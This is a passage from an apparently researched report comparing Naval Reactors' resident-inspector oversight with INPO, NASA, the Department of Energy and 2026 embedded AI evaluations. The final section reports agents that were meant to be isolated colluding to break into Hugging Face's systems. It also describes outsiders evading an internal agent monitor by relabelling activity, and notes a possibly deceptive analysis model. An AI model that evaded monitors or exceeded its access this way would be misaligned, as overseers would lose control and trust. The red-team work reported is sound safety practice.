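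On either account, the reactor shut down, which protected it but left the crew without the power they needed. Rickover was responsible for the reactor and its restart procedures, though not for the seawater pipe. His office later changed the procedures so that crews could recover propulsion faster after a shutdown. The loss of *Thresher* therefore belongs in any account of the Program's safety, even though it does not contradict the claim of no reactor accidents. An overseer judged only on whether the fuel stays intact has a reason to prefer a reactor that shuts down too readily.

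The court of inquiry on *Scorpion* could not establish why it sank. Investigators have suggested a torpedo or battery explosion, among other causes, and there is no good evidence that the reactor caused the sinking.

After *Thresher*, the Navy created a separate programme called SUBSAFE, which certifies that a submarine's hull and seawater systems can keep water out and that the submarine can surface in an emergency. The Navy has not lost a certified submarine since. *Scorpion*, which was lost later, had not received full certification. SUBSAFE relies on documented proof and audits, and it keeps technical decisions separate from the management of cost and schedule. Its success suggests that a safety programme can be strict without putting one office in charge of everything.

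### Leaks, false test results and bad welds

Other incidents did not threaten a reactor but test how well the overseers notice problems. Since 1973 the ships have deliberately released up to 0.4 curie of long-lived gamma radioactivity a year more than 12 miles from land, under the Navy's own limits. Releases in harbours have been far smaller every year since 1971. The Department of Energy handbook compares the whole Program's releases with those of one typical commercial reactor.

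In August 2008 the Navy told Japan that the submarine USS *Houston* had been leaking slightly radioactive water. The Navy had discovered the leak during maintenance in Hawaii, and it later said that the leak had probably begun about two years earlier. The submarine had visited Japanese ports during that time. The amount of radioactivity was minute and the harm was negligible, but the leak is revealing because it probably went undetected for about two years in a reactor plant that was entirely Naval Reactors' responsibility.

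Naval Reactors was also responsible for the training reactor at Windsor, Connecticut. Two former instructors there made 17 allegations about leaking valves, asbestos dust, frequent shutdowns and careless disposal of contaminated material. GAO (1980) found that five involved violations of procedure. None had exposed anyone to radiation, though one could have caused a serious injury, and the site had taken steps to prevent all five from happening again. GAO found no basic weakness in the site's safety.

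That result is reassuring but not conclusive. The events had lasted from a few minutes to a few days, and GAO arrived about a year later, so it had to rely on Windsor's records and interviews with people who worked there. It warned readers to qualify the findings accordingly.

The most serious known failure of honesty was at the Navy's training site in Charleston, which is also part of the Program. Sailors there had shared answers to an exam that qualified them to supervise watches on a training reactor and instruct students. Admiral John Richardson, then director of Naval Reactors, told the Associated Press in August 2014 that the cheating had gone on for at least seven years. By then the Navy had implicated 78 enlisted sailors and was discharging at least 34. It learned of the cheating when a sailor who was offered the answers reported it.

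No reactor was damaged, and the sailors also had to pass other tests. But the Program relies on examinations to decide who can run a reactor, and for seven years some of the results were false. The Charleston ring is also evidence about how honestly people in the Program report faults. Dozens of sailors kept the secret, even though the organisation constantly stresses personal integrity. When one of them spoke up, the Navy investigated and publicly announced the cheating within days.

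A damaged reactor would be much harder to hide than cheating on a written test, which leaves little physical evidence. Damaged fuel contaminates the cooling water, and the crew, the maintenance yard and the laboratory in Idaho would all have a chance to notice. The Charleston cheating case is therefore a better reason to doubt the Program's figures on training and compliance than its claim about accidents.

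In September 2024, Newport News Shipbuilding told the Navy that some of its welders had not followed required procedures. *Navy identifies three vessels impacted by faulty shipyard weld work* (Ziezulewicz, 2024) reported that the Navy had found three affected vessels and was reviewing at least 23 ships. The Navy said that the welds were not on components that would affect the ships' safety or operation, so the welds were probably outside the reactor plants, which would make them the responsibility of the company and the Supervisor of Shipbuilding. Naval Reactors still had reason for concern, because the same yard welds reactor plants.

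A sailor, two former instructors and a shipbuilder raised the alarm in these cases. There is no sign that a Naval Reactors field office found any of the problems first. The field offices may still be effective, since the public rarely hears about the faults they catch. But even with frequent inspections, the Program still needed people who were willing to report what they had seen, and the Windsor instructors took their complaints outside the Program.

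### The Soviet navy's reactors

The Soviet navy also had secrecy, military discipline and a government willing to spend heavily on submarines. It built about 250 nuclear submarines, most of them with two reactors, and had at least five serious reactor accidents.

| Year | Submarine | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | K-19 | A leak cut off cooling to one reactor in the North Atlantic |
| 1965 | K-11 | A reactor started up out of control during refuelling in Severodvinsk |
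| 1968 | K-27 | Fuel partly melted in a reactor cooled by liquid metal |
| 1970 | K-320 | A reactor started up out of control in a shipyard in Gorky |
| 1985 | K-431 | A reactor exploded during refuelling near Vladivostok |

K-19 had no permanent backup cooling system for its reactor. Crewmen had to go into the reactor compartment and build a makeshift one from spare pipe, and eight of them died of radiation sickness within weeks. On K-431, the reactor lid rose too far while workers were lifting it and pulled out the control rods, causing an explosion that killed ten people.

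Luck is a less plausible explanation here than in the comparison with commercial reactors. If the two navies had run their reactors for equally long and with equal risk, there would be a 1 in 32 chance that all five accidents were Soviet. The Soviet total may well be higher than five, which would make luck even less plausible.

Secrecy and military command are clearly not enough to make reactors safe, and in the Soviet Union secrecy probably made them more dangerous. The government concealed most of these accidents until around the time the state collapsed, so the public could not demand improvements. According to an article from the Naval Submarine League, a US association, the Soviet navy also often disposed of radioactive waste in ways it knew to be risky. The US Navy also dumped solid radioactive waste at sea, and did not ban the practice until 1970.

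Three of the five accidents happened in shipyards, during refuelling or construction. In the United States, Naval Reactors headquarters would have had to approve the procedures for this kind of work, and its staff stationed in the yard could have stopped it. One of them might well have objected to the way the workers were lifting K-431's reactor lid.

However, the comparison cannot show that such a person made the difference, because the two programmes differed in almost every other way. Soviet leaders rushed the early submarines to sea to catch up with the Americans. Soviet factories had worse quality control, many sailors were conscripts, and K-27 used a type of cooling that the US Navy had tried in *Seawolf* and abandoned. The Soviet Union also had its own inspectors and safety rules, but managers could override them when a ship was late. The accidents are better evidence against putting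 production ahead of safety than for any particular way of organising oversight.

The Soviet navy hid its reactor accidents for decades, so the American record could be incomplete too, but the US Navy would have found accidents much harder to hide. American sailors can talk to journalists and members of Congress, their families can sue, and both GAO and state environmental agencies have inspected Program sites. The US Navy could perhaps have concealed brief damage to a reactor far out at sea, but a disaster like the one on K-431 would have been very difficult to keep secret for long.

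### Other explanations for the record

Even if the record is accurate and luck played little part, the reason may be something other than oversight, such as the reactors being small and similar to each other. Small reactors are easier to cool, and since the ships all use pressurised water, engineers can apply what they learn from one to many others. But with 33 core designs, the reactors are hardly standardised, and small reactors can still be deadly. SL-1, a tiny Army reactor, killed three men in 1961 after an operator pulled its central control rod too far out by hand. Moving that one rod was enough to cause a violent power surge.

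The SL-1 accident suggests that conservative design is a better explanation. SL-1 was not safe with its most important rod removed, the kind of fault that students at the Bettis school had to design against. Naval fuel is also built to contain its fission products under the shock of battle, which gives it a large margin in ordinary use. GAO thought the prototypes might exceed some commercial safety requirements because they were rugged and small.

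Generous funding probably matters too, although someone still has to choose to put safety first. Houston thanked Congress in 2026 for its "historically strong support", and the latest budget request comes to about $25 million for each operating reactor, not counting what the Navy pays for the ships. With this much money, the office can afford to test a valve seal for months or replace a doubtful part. But money did not get the *Gerald R. Ford*'s elevators working on time, and many of Naval Reactors' own buildings date from the late 1940s.

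Another factor is the crews' qualifications. In 1991 a shift supervisor at a naval prototype reactor needed a technical degree and at least five years of training, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required a high school diploma and four years of experience and training for the same job at a commercial plant. Ordinary naval discipline does not adequately explain the safety record, because the same Navy has had deadly accidents unrelated to its reactors. In 2017 the destroyers *Fitzgerald* and *John S. McCain* collided separately with merchant ships, and 17 sailors died.

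The January 2005 crash of the submarine USS *San Francisco* allows a closer comparison. The submarine hit an undersea mountain at high speed, killing one sailor and injuring most of the crew. The navigators had missed warnings of the hazard on other charts. But the reactor survived the crash, and the submarine returned to Guam under its own power. The navigators and reactor operators served under the same captain in the same service, so the reactor's better performance must have come from something specific to the nuclear side, such as its design, training or oversight.

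These explanations are hard to separate because Naval Reactors is responsible for most of them. It approved the rugged designs, trained and examined the operators, and persuaded Congress to pay. The record is therefore fairly good evidence for the whole combination, at least when one office controls a mature technology from design to disposal. It is weak evidence for the resident inspectors alone, since the Program has never run its reactors without them. A researcher with access to the incident reports could look for the inspectors' effect by comparing shipyards that had larger and smaller field offices for the same amount of nuclear work. The comparison would have to use serious faults, which are common enough, because accidents are too rare.

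## Attempts to copy the model in civilian nuclear power and at NASA

Other organisations have copied only some of the Program's methods, usually after a disaster, so their results may help show what each method contributes.

### What Rickover told Congress after Three Mile Island

On 24 May 1979, eight weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, a House subcommittee asked Rickover how he kept his reactors safe. He refused to judge the accident, saying that not all the facts were in, that the dispute over who would pay might end up in court, and that naval plants differed significantly from commercial ones (Rickover 1979, *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*).

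A naval plant has to withstand battle shock far worse than the earthquakes a power station must survive. If a power station shuts down, others on the grid can take over, but a ship has only its own plant. Rickover therefore wanted large safety margins in almost every component. People often pressed him to save weight by thinning the radiation shielding. He replied that removing 100 tons of it from a typical submarine would make the ship only 2 per cent lighter and expose the crew to ten times as much radiation. The Navy could pay for such margins because it needed its ships to return, whereas a utility would have had to persuade its state regulator to let it charge customers for them.

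Rickover thought that the known facts about the accident supported his principles, such as requiring technically trained managers and making a single person responsible. But he warned the subcommittee against looking for a gimmick. An admiral whose conventional ships kept breaking down had once asked him for one procedure, which Rickover's staff used to identify faulty equipment. The admiral received it, but his ships continued to break down. Rickover said that people could not "separate out and use the pieces" they liked and discard the ones that were too hard.

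This warning was convenient for Rickover, because he could blame the failure of any partial copy of his system on the parts left out. The warning is still plausible for some pairs of methods. For example, honest reports are of little use unless someone who understands them has the power to act.

Rickover had already applied nearly the whole system to one civilian plant. His office was responsible for the Shippingport Atomic Power Station in Pennsylvania, which supplied electricity from 1957 to 1982. A utility operated it, but the government owned the reactor and Rickover's engineers controlled the technical decisions. They also published much of the design so that industry could learn from it. Shippingport never had a serious reactor accident, but this is weak evidence for his system. If commercial reactors melt down about once in 5,000 reactor-years, an average one has a better than 99 per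 cent chance of running for 25 years without a meltdown.

The NRC took an interest in Rickover's training methods, and its staff used his testimony to compare the Navy's operators with commercial ones, whom the utilities recruited from their conventional power stations, from government reactors and "off-the-street". Rickover's *An Assessment of the GPU Nuclear Corporation Organization and Senior Management*, written after he retired, examined whether the company was competent to run the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. However, nobody gave his old office, or a new one like it, authority over commercial plants.

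### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The civilian nuclear industry set up its own overseer, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which opened in Atlanta in December 1979. The utilities were already planning it when a presidential commission said that October that they should set and police their own safety standards. INPO's first head was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral who had been the first captain of *Nautilus*. His successor, Zack Pate, had also commanded a nuclear submarine, and many of the staff came from the nuclear navy. Every company that runs a US commercial power reactor is a member.

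About every two years, an INPO team that includes engineers and operators on loan from other utilities visits each plant for a couple of weeks. The team watches people work in the control room and on maintenance jobs, looking for possible improvements as well as broken rules. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It shares the rating with the company's chief executive but does not make it public.

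INPO cannot shut a reactor or fine its owner, so it relies on other kinds of pressure:

- **Other chief executives.** They meet privately once a year and learn how each plant has done. An executive with a bad plant has to face colleagues who fear that another accident anywhere could close all their reactors.
- **Insurance.** The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums.
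- **The regulator.** A company that ignores INPO has to reckon with the NRC, which can shut its plant.

At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, these pressures did not lead to large changes until the NRC closed the plant. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much result. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the shutdown after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board bluntly that its management was at fault, and the two top executives soon left.

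Commercial plants improved after 1979. The typical US reactor shut down unexpectedly about seven times in 1980, but less than once a year by the late 1990s. Over roughly the same period, US reactors' output rose from less than 60 per cent of the maximum possible to about 90 per cent. No US commercial reactor has had a core meltdown since Three Mile Island.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO. The NRC tightened its rules after the accident and stationed resident inspectors at every plant. The utilities bought better training simulators and gained experience, and some of the worst plants closed. The utilities also had a strong financial reason to prevent shutdowns, since an idle reactor earns nothing. They all joined INPO at about the same time, so there is no group of similar plants outside it to compare them with. A researcher with access to INPO's ratings could check whether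 poor ones predicted later trouble, but INPO keeps them confidential.

INPO and the NRC have also both missed a serious danger. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held in the high-pressure water. Neither INPO's visitors nor the NRC's resident inspectors had discovered the hole, although it had taken years to form.

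### How NASA had weakened its own oversight

NASA began studying the Navy before it lost the space shuttle *Columbia*. Its administrator, Sean O'Keefe, started an exchange in August 2002, and the first findings came out that December. The exchange concentrated on SUBSAFE, the programme that certifies submarines' hulls and seawater systems. NASA (2002) noted that the Navy set achievable safety requirements and seldom waived them, and that an organisation independent of the programme managers checked compliance. It suggested that NASA consider a similar organisation. Six weeks later, *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth and all seven astronauts died. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had damaged a wing during the launch.

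The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how NASA moved away from close oversight in the 1990s. A 1996 contract gave one company responsibility for much of the Shuttle's operation, including a good deal of its safety work. NASA replaced "oversight", meaning detailed inspection, with "insight", meaning reviews and statistics. It cut mandatory inspection points by more than half, and many of its experienced engineers changed jobs. NASA then had to depend on the contractor to find and solve problems.

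Exceptions had become normal too. NASA listed 4,222 Shuttle components as most critical, meaning that their failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. It had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, and more than a third of those waivers had gone unreviewed for ten years. Foam had hit the Shuttle so often that managers treated it as a maintenance problem. When engineers asked for pictures of *Columbia*'s wing in orbit, managers expected them to show first that the damage was dangerous, which the engineers needed the pictures to determine.

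NASA had tried to make its safety staff more independent once before, after it lost *Challenger* in 1986. It created a safety office at headquarters, but the safety staff at its field centres still got most of their money from the programmes they were supposed to check, so they could have to worry about upsetting the managers who funded them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same weakness in 2003.

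This is evidence of what can happen when an agency gives up inspectors and expertise, but it does not prove that these cuts caused the accident. The Shuttle had been shedding foam since its early flights, long before the 1996 contract.

### Two accounts of how Naval Reactors works

NASA's second report on the exchange came out in July 2003, and the accident board's report followed in August. Both praised Naval Reactors but gave conflicting accounts of how it was organised.

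According to the board, Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE keep technical decisions separate from programme management, so that managers worried about cost and schedule cannot waive a safety requirement. NASA wrote that Naval Reactors was organised more like the Shuttle programme than like SUBSAFE. Technical staff and project officers at Naval Reactors all reported to the same director. The Navy did separate the two functions for the parts of a submarine outside the reactor plant, where a programme manager needed the agreement of an independent chief engineer.

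NASA's account is more accurate about the top of Naval Reactors, but the board's is true one level down, where a project officer cannot simply overrule the engineers. The difference mattered because the board used Naval Reactors to support its recommendation that NASA create an independent technical authority, and the technical authority at Naval Reactors, though powerful, is not independent of the programme. The proposed NASA body would control the Shuttle's technical requirements, have the sole power to waive them, and get its money directly from headquarters.

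The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also had close links to the office it praised. Its executive secretary, Theron Bradley, had worked at Naval Reactors headquarters from 1969 to 2002, and five of the board's support staff came from the Program. These people knew a lot about managing dangerous technology, but they were unlikely to be the office's harshest critics. The board also chose its examples because they had succeeded, and did not look for organisations with similar methods that had failed.

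NASA's own team was more cautious about what the agency could copy. It pointed out that naval reactors usually fail slowly enough for the crew to respond, while a failure on the Shuttle could destroy it within moments. The team offered three ways to make safety decisions. The project manager could have the final word after hearing everyone, all participants could have an equal right to escalate a dispute, or the manager could share a veto with an engineer and a safety official. Naval Reactors uses something like the second method. The team also proposed a kind of technical court of appeal that would hear engineers' judgements even when they lacked full data. This might have helped the people who asked for pictures of *Columbia*'s wing.

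Bowman was also cautious, telling a House committee when he explained his organisation that he was not qualified to suggest changes at NASA. A rear admiral from NAVSEA also testified at the hearing, according to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*.

### What NASA set up and why it changed

NASA set up an engineering and safety centre in 2003 to do independent tests and analysis. By early 2005 it had made its chief engineer the independent technical authority. The chief engineer gave warrants to experts, each of whom controlled the requirements for a system or technical field. A Shuttle manager needed the expert's approval to depart from one of those requirements, and the Shuttle programme did not pay the expert's salary.

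This arrangement lasted about a year. Michael Griffin, who became administrator in April 2005, thought the engineering departments at NASA's field centres should hold technical authority because most of the specialists worked there. The warrant holders had formed a second chain of command alongside those departments. Under Griffin's version, in place by 2006, technical authority ran from the chief engineer through the centre directors to a chief engineer assigned to each programme. The programme managers had a separate chain of command, and the administrator settled any dispute that neither side would drop.

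The new system was tested early, in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the Shuttle *Discovery* until engineers had redesigned more of the foam on its fuel tank. Griffin overruled them. They did not take the matter further, because they thought the foam mainly endangered the vehicle, and the crew could wait in the space station for rescue if it was damaged. *Discovery* flew safely in July. The officials had stated their objection openly, which was an improvement on 2003, but they could not stop the launch. A similar dispute at Naval Reactors would also have gone to one person at the top, although that person would have been a nuclear engineer with years in the Program.

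The Shuttle flew 22 more times after *Columbia* and no more crews died, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two Shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate there was still about a two-in-three chance of 22 safe flights. NASA had also redesigned the tank and begun inspecting each Shuttle in orbit, and either change could have reduced the risk without any new technical authority.

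Griffin could replace the warrant system without asking Congress because it rested only on NASA's own policy. The law sets out the powers of the director of Naval Reactors, so a new secretary of the navy could not have changed Bowman's powers without Congress.

### What the Navy told the Department of Energy

Naval Reactors' parent department, the Department of Energy, was another possible imitator of the model at its weapons plants. In 2003 the department planned to change how it oversaw the contractors that ran the plants by offering larger rewards for meeting budgets and deadlines, giving its field offices more responsibility, and relying more on the contractors' assessments of themselves. At the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Public Meeting* (2003), board member Bruce Matthews worried that this might bring the plants "a little closer to the edge" of a nuclear accident. Matthews,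 who had spent many years working for the contractors, thought the department's previous system had struck a good balance between productivity and safety.

The board invited Thomas Beckett, the deputy director of Naval Reactors, and Storm Kauffman, its head of reactor safety, to explain their approach. Beckett warned that the lessons might not transfer to organisations with different missions, cultures, leaders or experience. He credited the office's success above all to its people, and called the office a "demanding and well-educated customer". Kauffman added that the government could never hand its responsibility for safety to a contractor.

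Their testimony suggested that the department was copying the wrong part of the Naval Reactors model. Kauffman quoted an old saying, "You don't get what you expect, you get what you inspect." Naval Reactors used self-assessment only alongside its own inspections, and it paid the laboratories no bonuses.

The board's technical director, Kent Fortenberry, asked why an office that approved nearly everything did not become a huge bottleneck. Kauffman answered that the staff put urgent problems first and, if they were unsure, chose a cautious temporary measure. Earlier that year, for example, they spent about 36 hours studying a circuit they had doubts about. They restricted how crews could operate the plant, then worked overtime on a permanent repair so they could lift the restriction. This is a good answer for a fleet of about a hundred reactors, but it would be less reassuring if the office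 had far more urgent problems than engineers.

Kauffman also said that naval officers at headquarters wear civilian clothes, so that a junior officer who is an expert on materials can argue with a captain who is not. Another organisation could easily copy this, but it would make little difference unless the junior officer knew more than the captain.

The board was a friendly audience, since several of its past and present members and staff had worked in the Program, and its vice chairman had been one of the Program's contractors for 12 years. Nobody asked the witnesses about a case in which their methods had failed.

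In 2004 the board formally recommended that the department strengthen its central technical expertise before delegating more responsibility. The department agreed and named two senior officials as central technical authorities, each with a small expert staff, but it still relied on contractors and field offices for most daily work. In February 2014 a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in the department's underground repository in New Mexico, which then closed for almost three years. Investigators blamed the contractors for packing the waste badly and criticised the department's field offices for poor oversight. The new officials did not prevent that failure, although they may have prevented others.

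### What the copies left out

| Case | Presence | Expertise | Authority | Secrecy | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shippingport, 1957–1982 | Copied | Copied | Copied | Mostly dropped | 25 years without a serious reactor accident |
| INPO, from 1979 | Visits about every two years | Copied | Dropped, with pressure from other executives and insurers instead | Confidential ratings | Far fewer unplanned shutdowns, but the hole at Davis-Besse went unnoticed |
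| NASA, from 2005 | Engineers assigned to each programme | Copied in part | Control of requirements, but no veto over a launch | Dropped | 22 Shuttle flights without losing a crew |
| Department of Energy, from 2004 | Field offices it already had | Small central staff | Limited powers for the new officials | Already in place | The 2014 waste accident |

Four cases with no comparison groups cannot show which feature of the model matters most. Each organisation was also reacting to an accident or a warning, and people tend to be more careful afterwards even if the organisation's structure stays the same.

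The cases count somewhat against the strictest version of Rickover's warning. Commercial plants became much more reliable with only part of his system, even if INPO deserves just some of the credit. Secrecy looks like the easiest part to do without, since Shippingport and the later Shuttle flights operated with little of it.

Expert reviewers and better training are fairly easy to accept because managers can still make the final decision. Authority is harder to copy because someone has to give it up, so three of the four organisations weakened it or left it out. Shippingport had the full version, but the government owned that reactor and Rickover did not have to take power from anyone. So none of these cases shows what would happen if a government office had Rickover's authority over a private company's own product.

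## Inspectors inside AI companies so far

In 2026 the frontier AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. The evaluators come from private organisations, not a government office. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this an embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators get roughly the same access to a company's systems, staff and documents as an employee.

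Until then, outside evaluators had mostly tested models over the internet, giving them tasks and studying the answers. This can show what a model is able to do, but not whether the company would notice if the model misbehaved while working for it. That now matters a great deal because the companies use their own models as agents, which carry out long tasks such as writing and running software with little supervision. Monitoring systems read the agents' activity and flag anything suspicious, and other controls limit what the agents can access. Outsiders can hardly test these safeguards without being given access inside the company.

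### The first assessments

In March 2026 an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past part of the company's monitoring of its internal agents. The monitor covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. METR found that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's activity, so the monitor was likely to miss it. A separate bug left agents that other agents had started unmonitored. Anthropic fixed that bug in less than a day.

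METR called the labelling flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure, which is good evidence that working inside the company helped. But the exercise covered only some of the monitoring systems, and METR's account does not mention testing whether anyone at Anthropic read the monitor's warnings and acted on them. Charnock and colleagues also found no sign of a formal procedure for cases where Anthropic declined to fix something.

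The second assessment followed an incident in July, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a test worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, for an independent analysis, which ran to 91 pages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the three investigators did the analysis. Two of them worked for METR, the third was Redwood's chief scientist, and they took no payment from OpenAI.

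OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine, and nearly all the data they saw came from a single week. The investigators and the company agreed on seven questions to answer about what the agents had done and why, including one that OpenAI had added. The scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in and the company's plans to prevent another.

The visit was supposed to last two days. At first the investigators had about 285 records of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI then invited them back twice and provided more records, and they substantially revised their report each time. In the end they spent six days on site, received about 1,300 records and spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI was generous to extend the visit, but the investigators had no right to an extension, and without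 one their report would have been much worse.

Wijk and colleagues also had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from the company. About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident were copies of the same model. The team caught the model making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. They could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either.

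Despite these limits, Wijk and colleagues thought the exercise set an excellent precedent. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the basic terms of the work, but Wijk and colleagues reported that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they had noted it.

METR's list of publications includes an October report on a third exercise, which has had less attention. One METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's own monitoring system, and they too found several new weaknesses. At both companies, one or two skilled outsiders needed only three weeks to find weaknesses that the staff had missed.

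### What the companies promised and what they have done

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would have desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised employee-like access too, and the heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support.

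In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the signatory companies also made a weaker promise to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could do this without letting anyone into its offices.

Anthropic has moved further towards its promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started work. The team has six people, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). However, it can require them to remove some sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Before METR published an assessment of the company in November, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, although METR was free to disclose the removal.

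Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. That could relieve the shortage of evaluators. But Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has more to lose than METR from a report that frightens customers. Anthropic acknowledged there was no settled way to pay for independent evaluation.

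OpenAI announced its own pilot on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It involves four organisations:

- Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months. They are studying whether training encourages models to work secretly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would be able to detect it.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Within that run, it sets its own priorities.
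- Transluce is spending six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire examines the internal workings of models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them.

Many safety researchers thought this fell well short of what Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read Slack, the messaging service where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that there were no standards for such assessments yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

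Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot because nobody had forced OpenAI to run it, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI had presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord and had not mentioned the stronger promise. Mowshowitz's assessment seems right. METR's freedom to choose what to look for in a major training run is a real advance on testing a finished model. But its evaluators could see only certain projects and speak only to certain staff, which is less access than an employee would normally have.

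### Whether staff may speak freely to evaluators

The rules on conversations are especially sensitive at OpenAI. On 9 October, five weeks before it announced the pilot, the company said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press covered the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says that an investigation found the three had broken its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

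The researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak recalled being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and objected that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had made other employees less willing to disagree openly about safety.

Outsiders cannot judge who is right without knowing what the researchers passed on and what the rules allowed. A company can reasonably require staff to follow its procedures even when they are speaking to an evaluator it trusts. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, the dismissals could lead employees who are unsure what they may share to tell evaluators nothing.

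The terms of the November pilot set clearer but restrictive rules for talking to employees and publishing what they say. OpenAI approves a list of employees who may talk to Apollo's team. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list.

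These rules protect readers from office gossip, and they probably make OpenAI more willing to give outsiders access. They do much less for an employee who wants to report something the company would rather hide. A worker at Knolls could take the same complaint directly to the Naval Reactors field office.

### How independent the evaluators are

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to the company, has too few staff and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

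Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Curi also reports that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work for METR. METR responded that it takes no funding from frontier AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation was over. The companies say that the field is small and that people who have built frontier models are well suited to evaluating them.

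The point about authority is the strongest of the three. METR has other sources of money, including about $71 million in commitments raised in six months of 2026. It can also hire more people and disclose its conflicts of interest, but it cannot give itself a right to stay. Friendship with the people under inspection is a real danger for any inspector who works in the same building for years, including a government one.

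### GovAI's seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, published their paper in September, after the first two assessments and before the current ones had begun. They set out seven questions that a company and its evaluators need to settle, and recommend an answer to each:

1. What do the evaluators examine? At a minimum, they should examine the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on those agents, and whether models behave as their developers intend throughout training and use.
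2. How do they gather information? They should test systems, question staff and read documents, with as much access as the company's own risk assessors or senior safety researchers. The company should explain any refusal.
3. How long do they stay? They should be there continuously.
4. When do they investigate? A serious incident or a major change should prompt a closer look. If a company cannot yet host evaluators continuously, it should at least hold regular reviews.
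5. What terms govern the work? The two sides should agree in advance on access, security, the evaluators' independence and their protection from lawsuits.
6. What do they publish? They should issue a detailed report at least once a quarter. The company may remove sensitive information, but not a finding it merely dislikes, and the evaluators should say whether the missing material matters.
7. Who hears about a serious problem? The evaluators should go first to a named senior employee who is responsible for safety, and then to the board or another oversight body if the problem remains.

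The case for continuous access is that an AI company constantly changes its models, monitors and permissions, so a good result in March may mean little by June. Civilian nuclear plants and the largest US banks already have resident inspectors. The main drawbacks are the shortage of qualified people and the risk that evaluators will adopt the company's views. Charnock and colleagues suggest that staff who work elsewhere should periodically review the residents' findings, much as visiting teams from Naval Reactors headquarters do.

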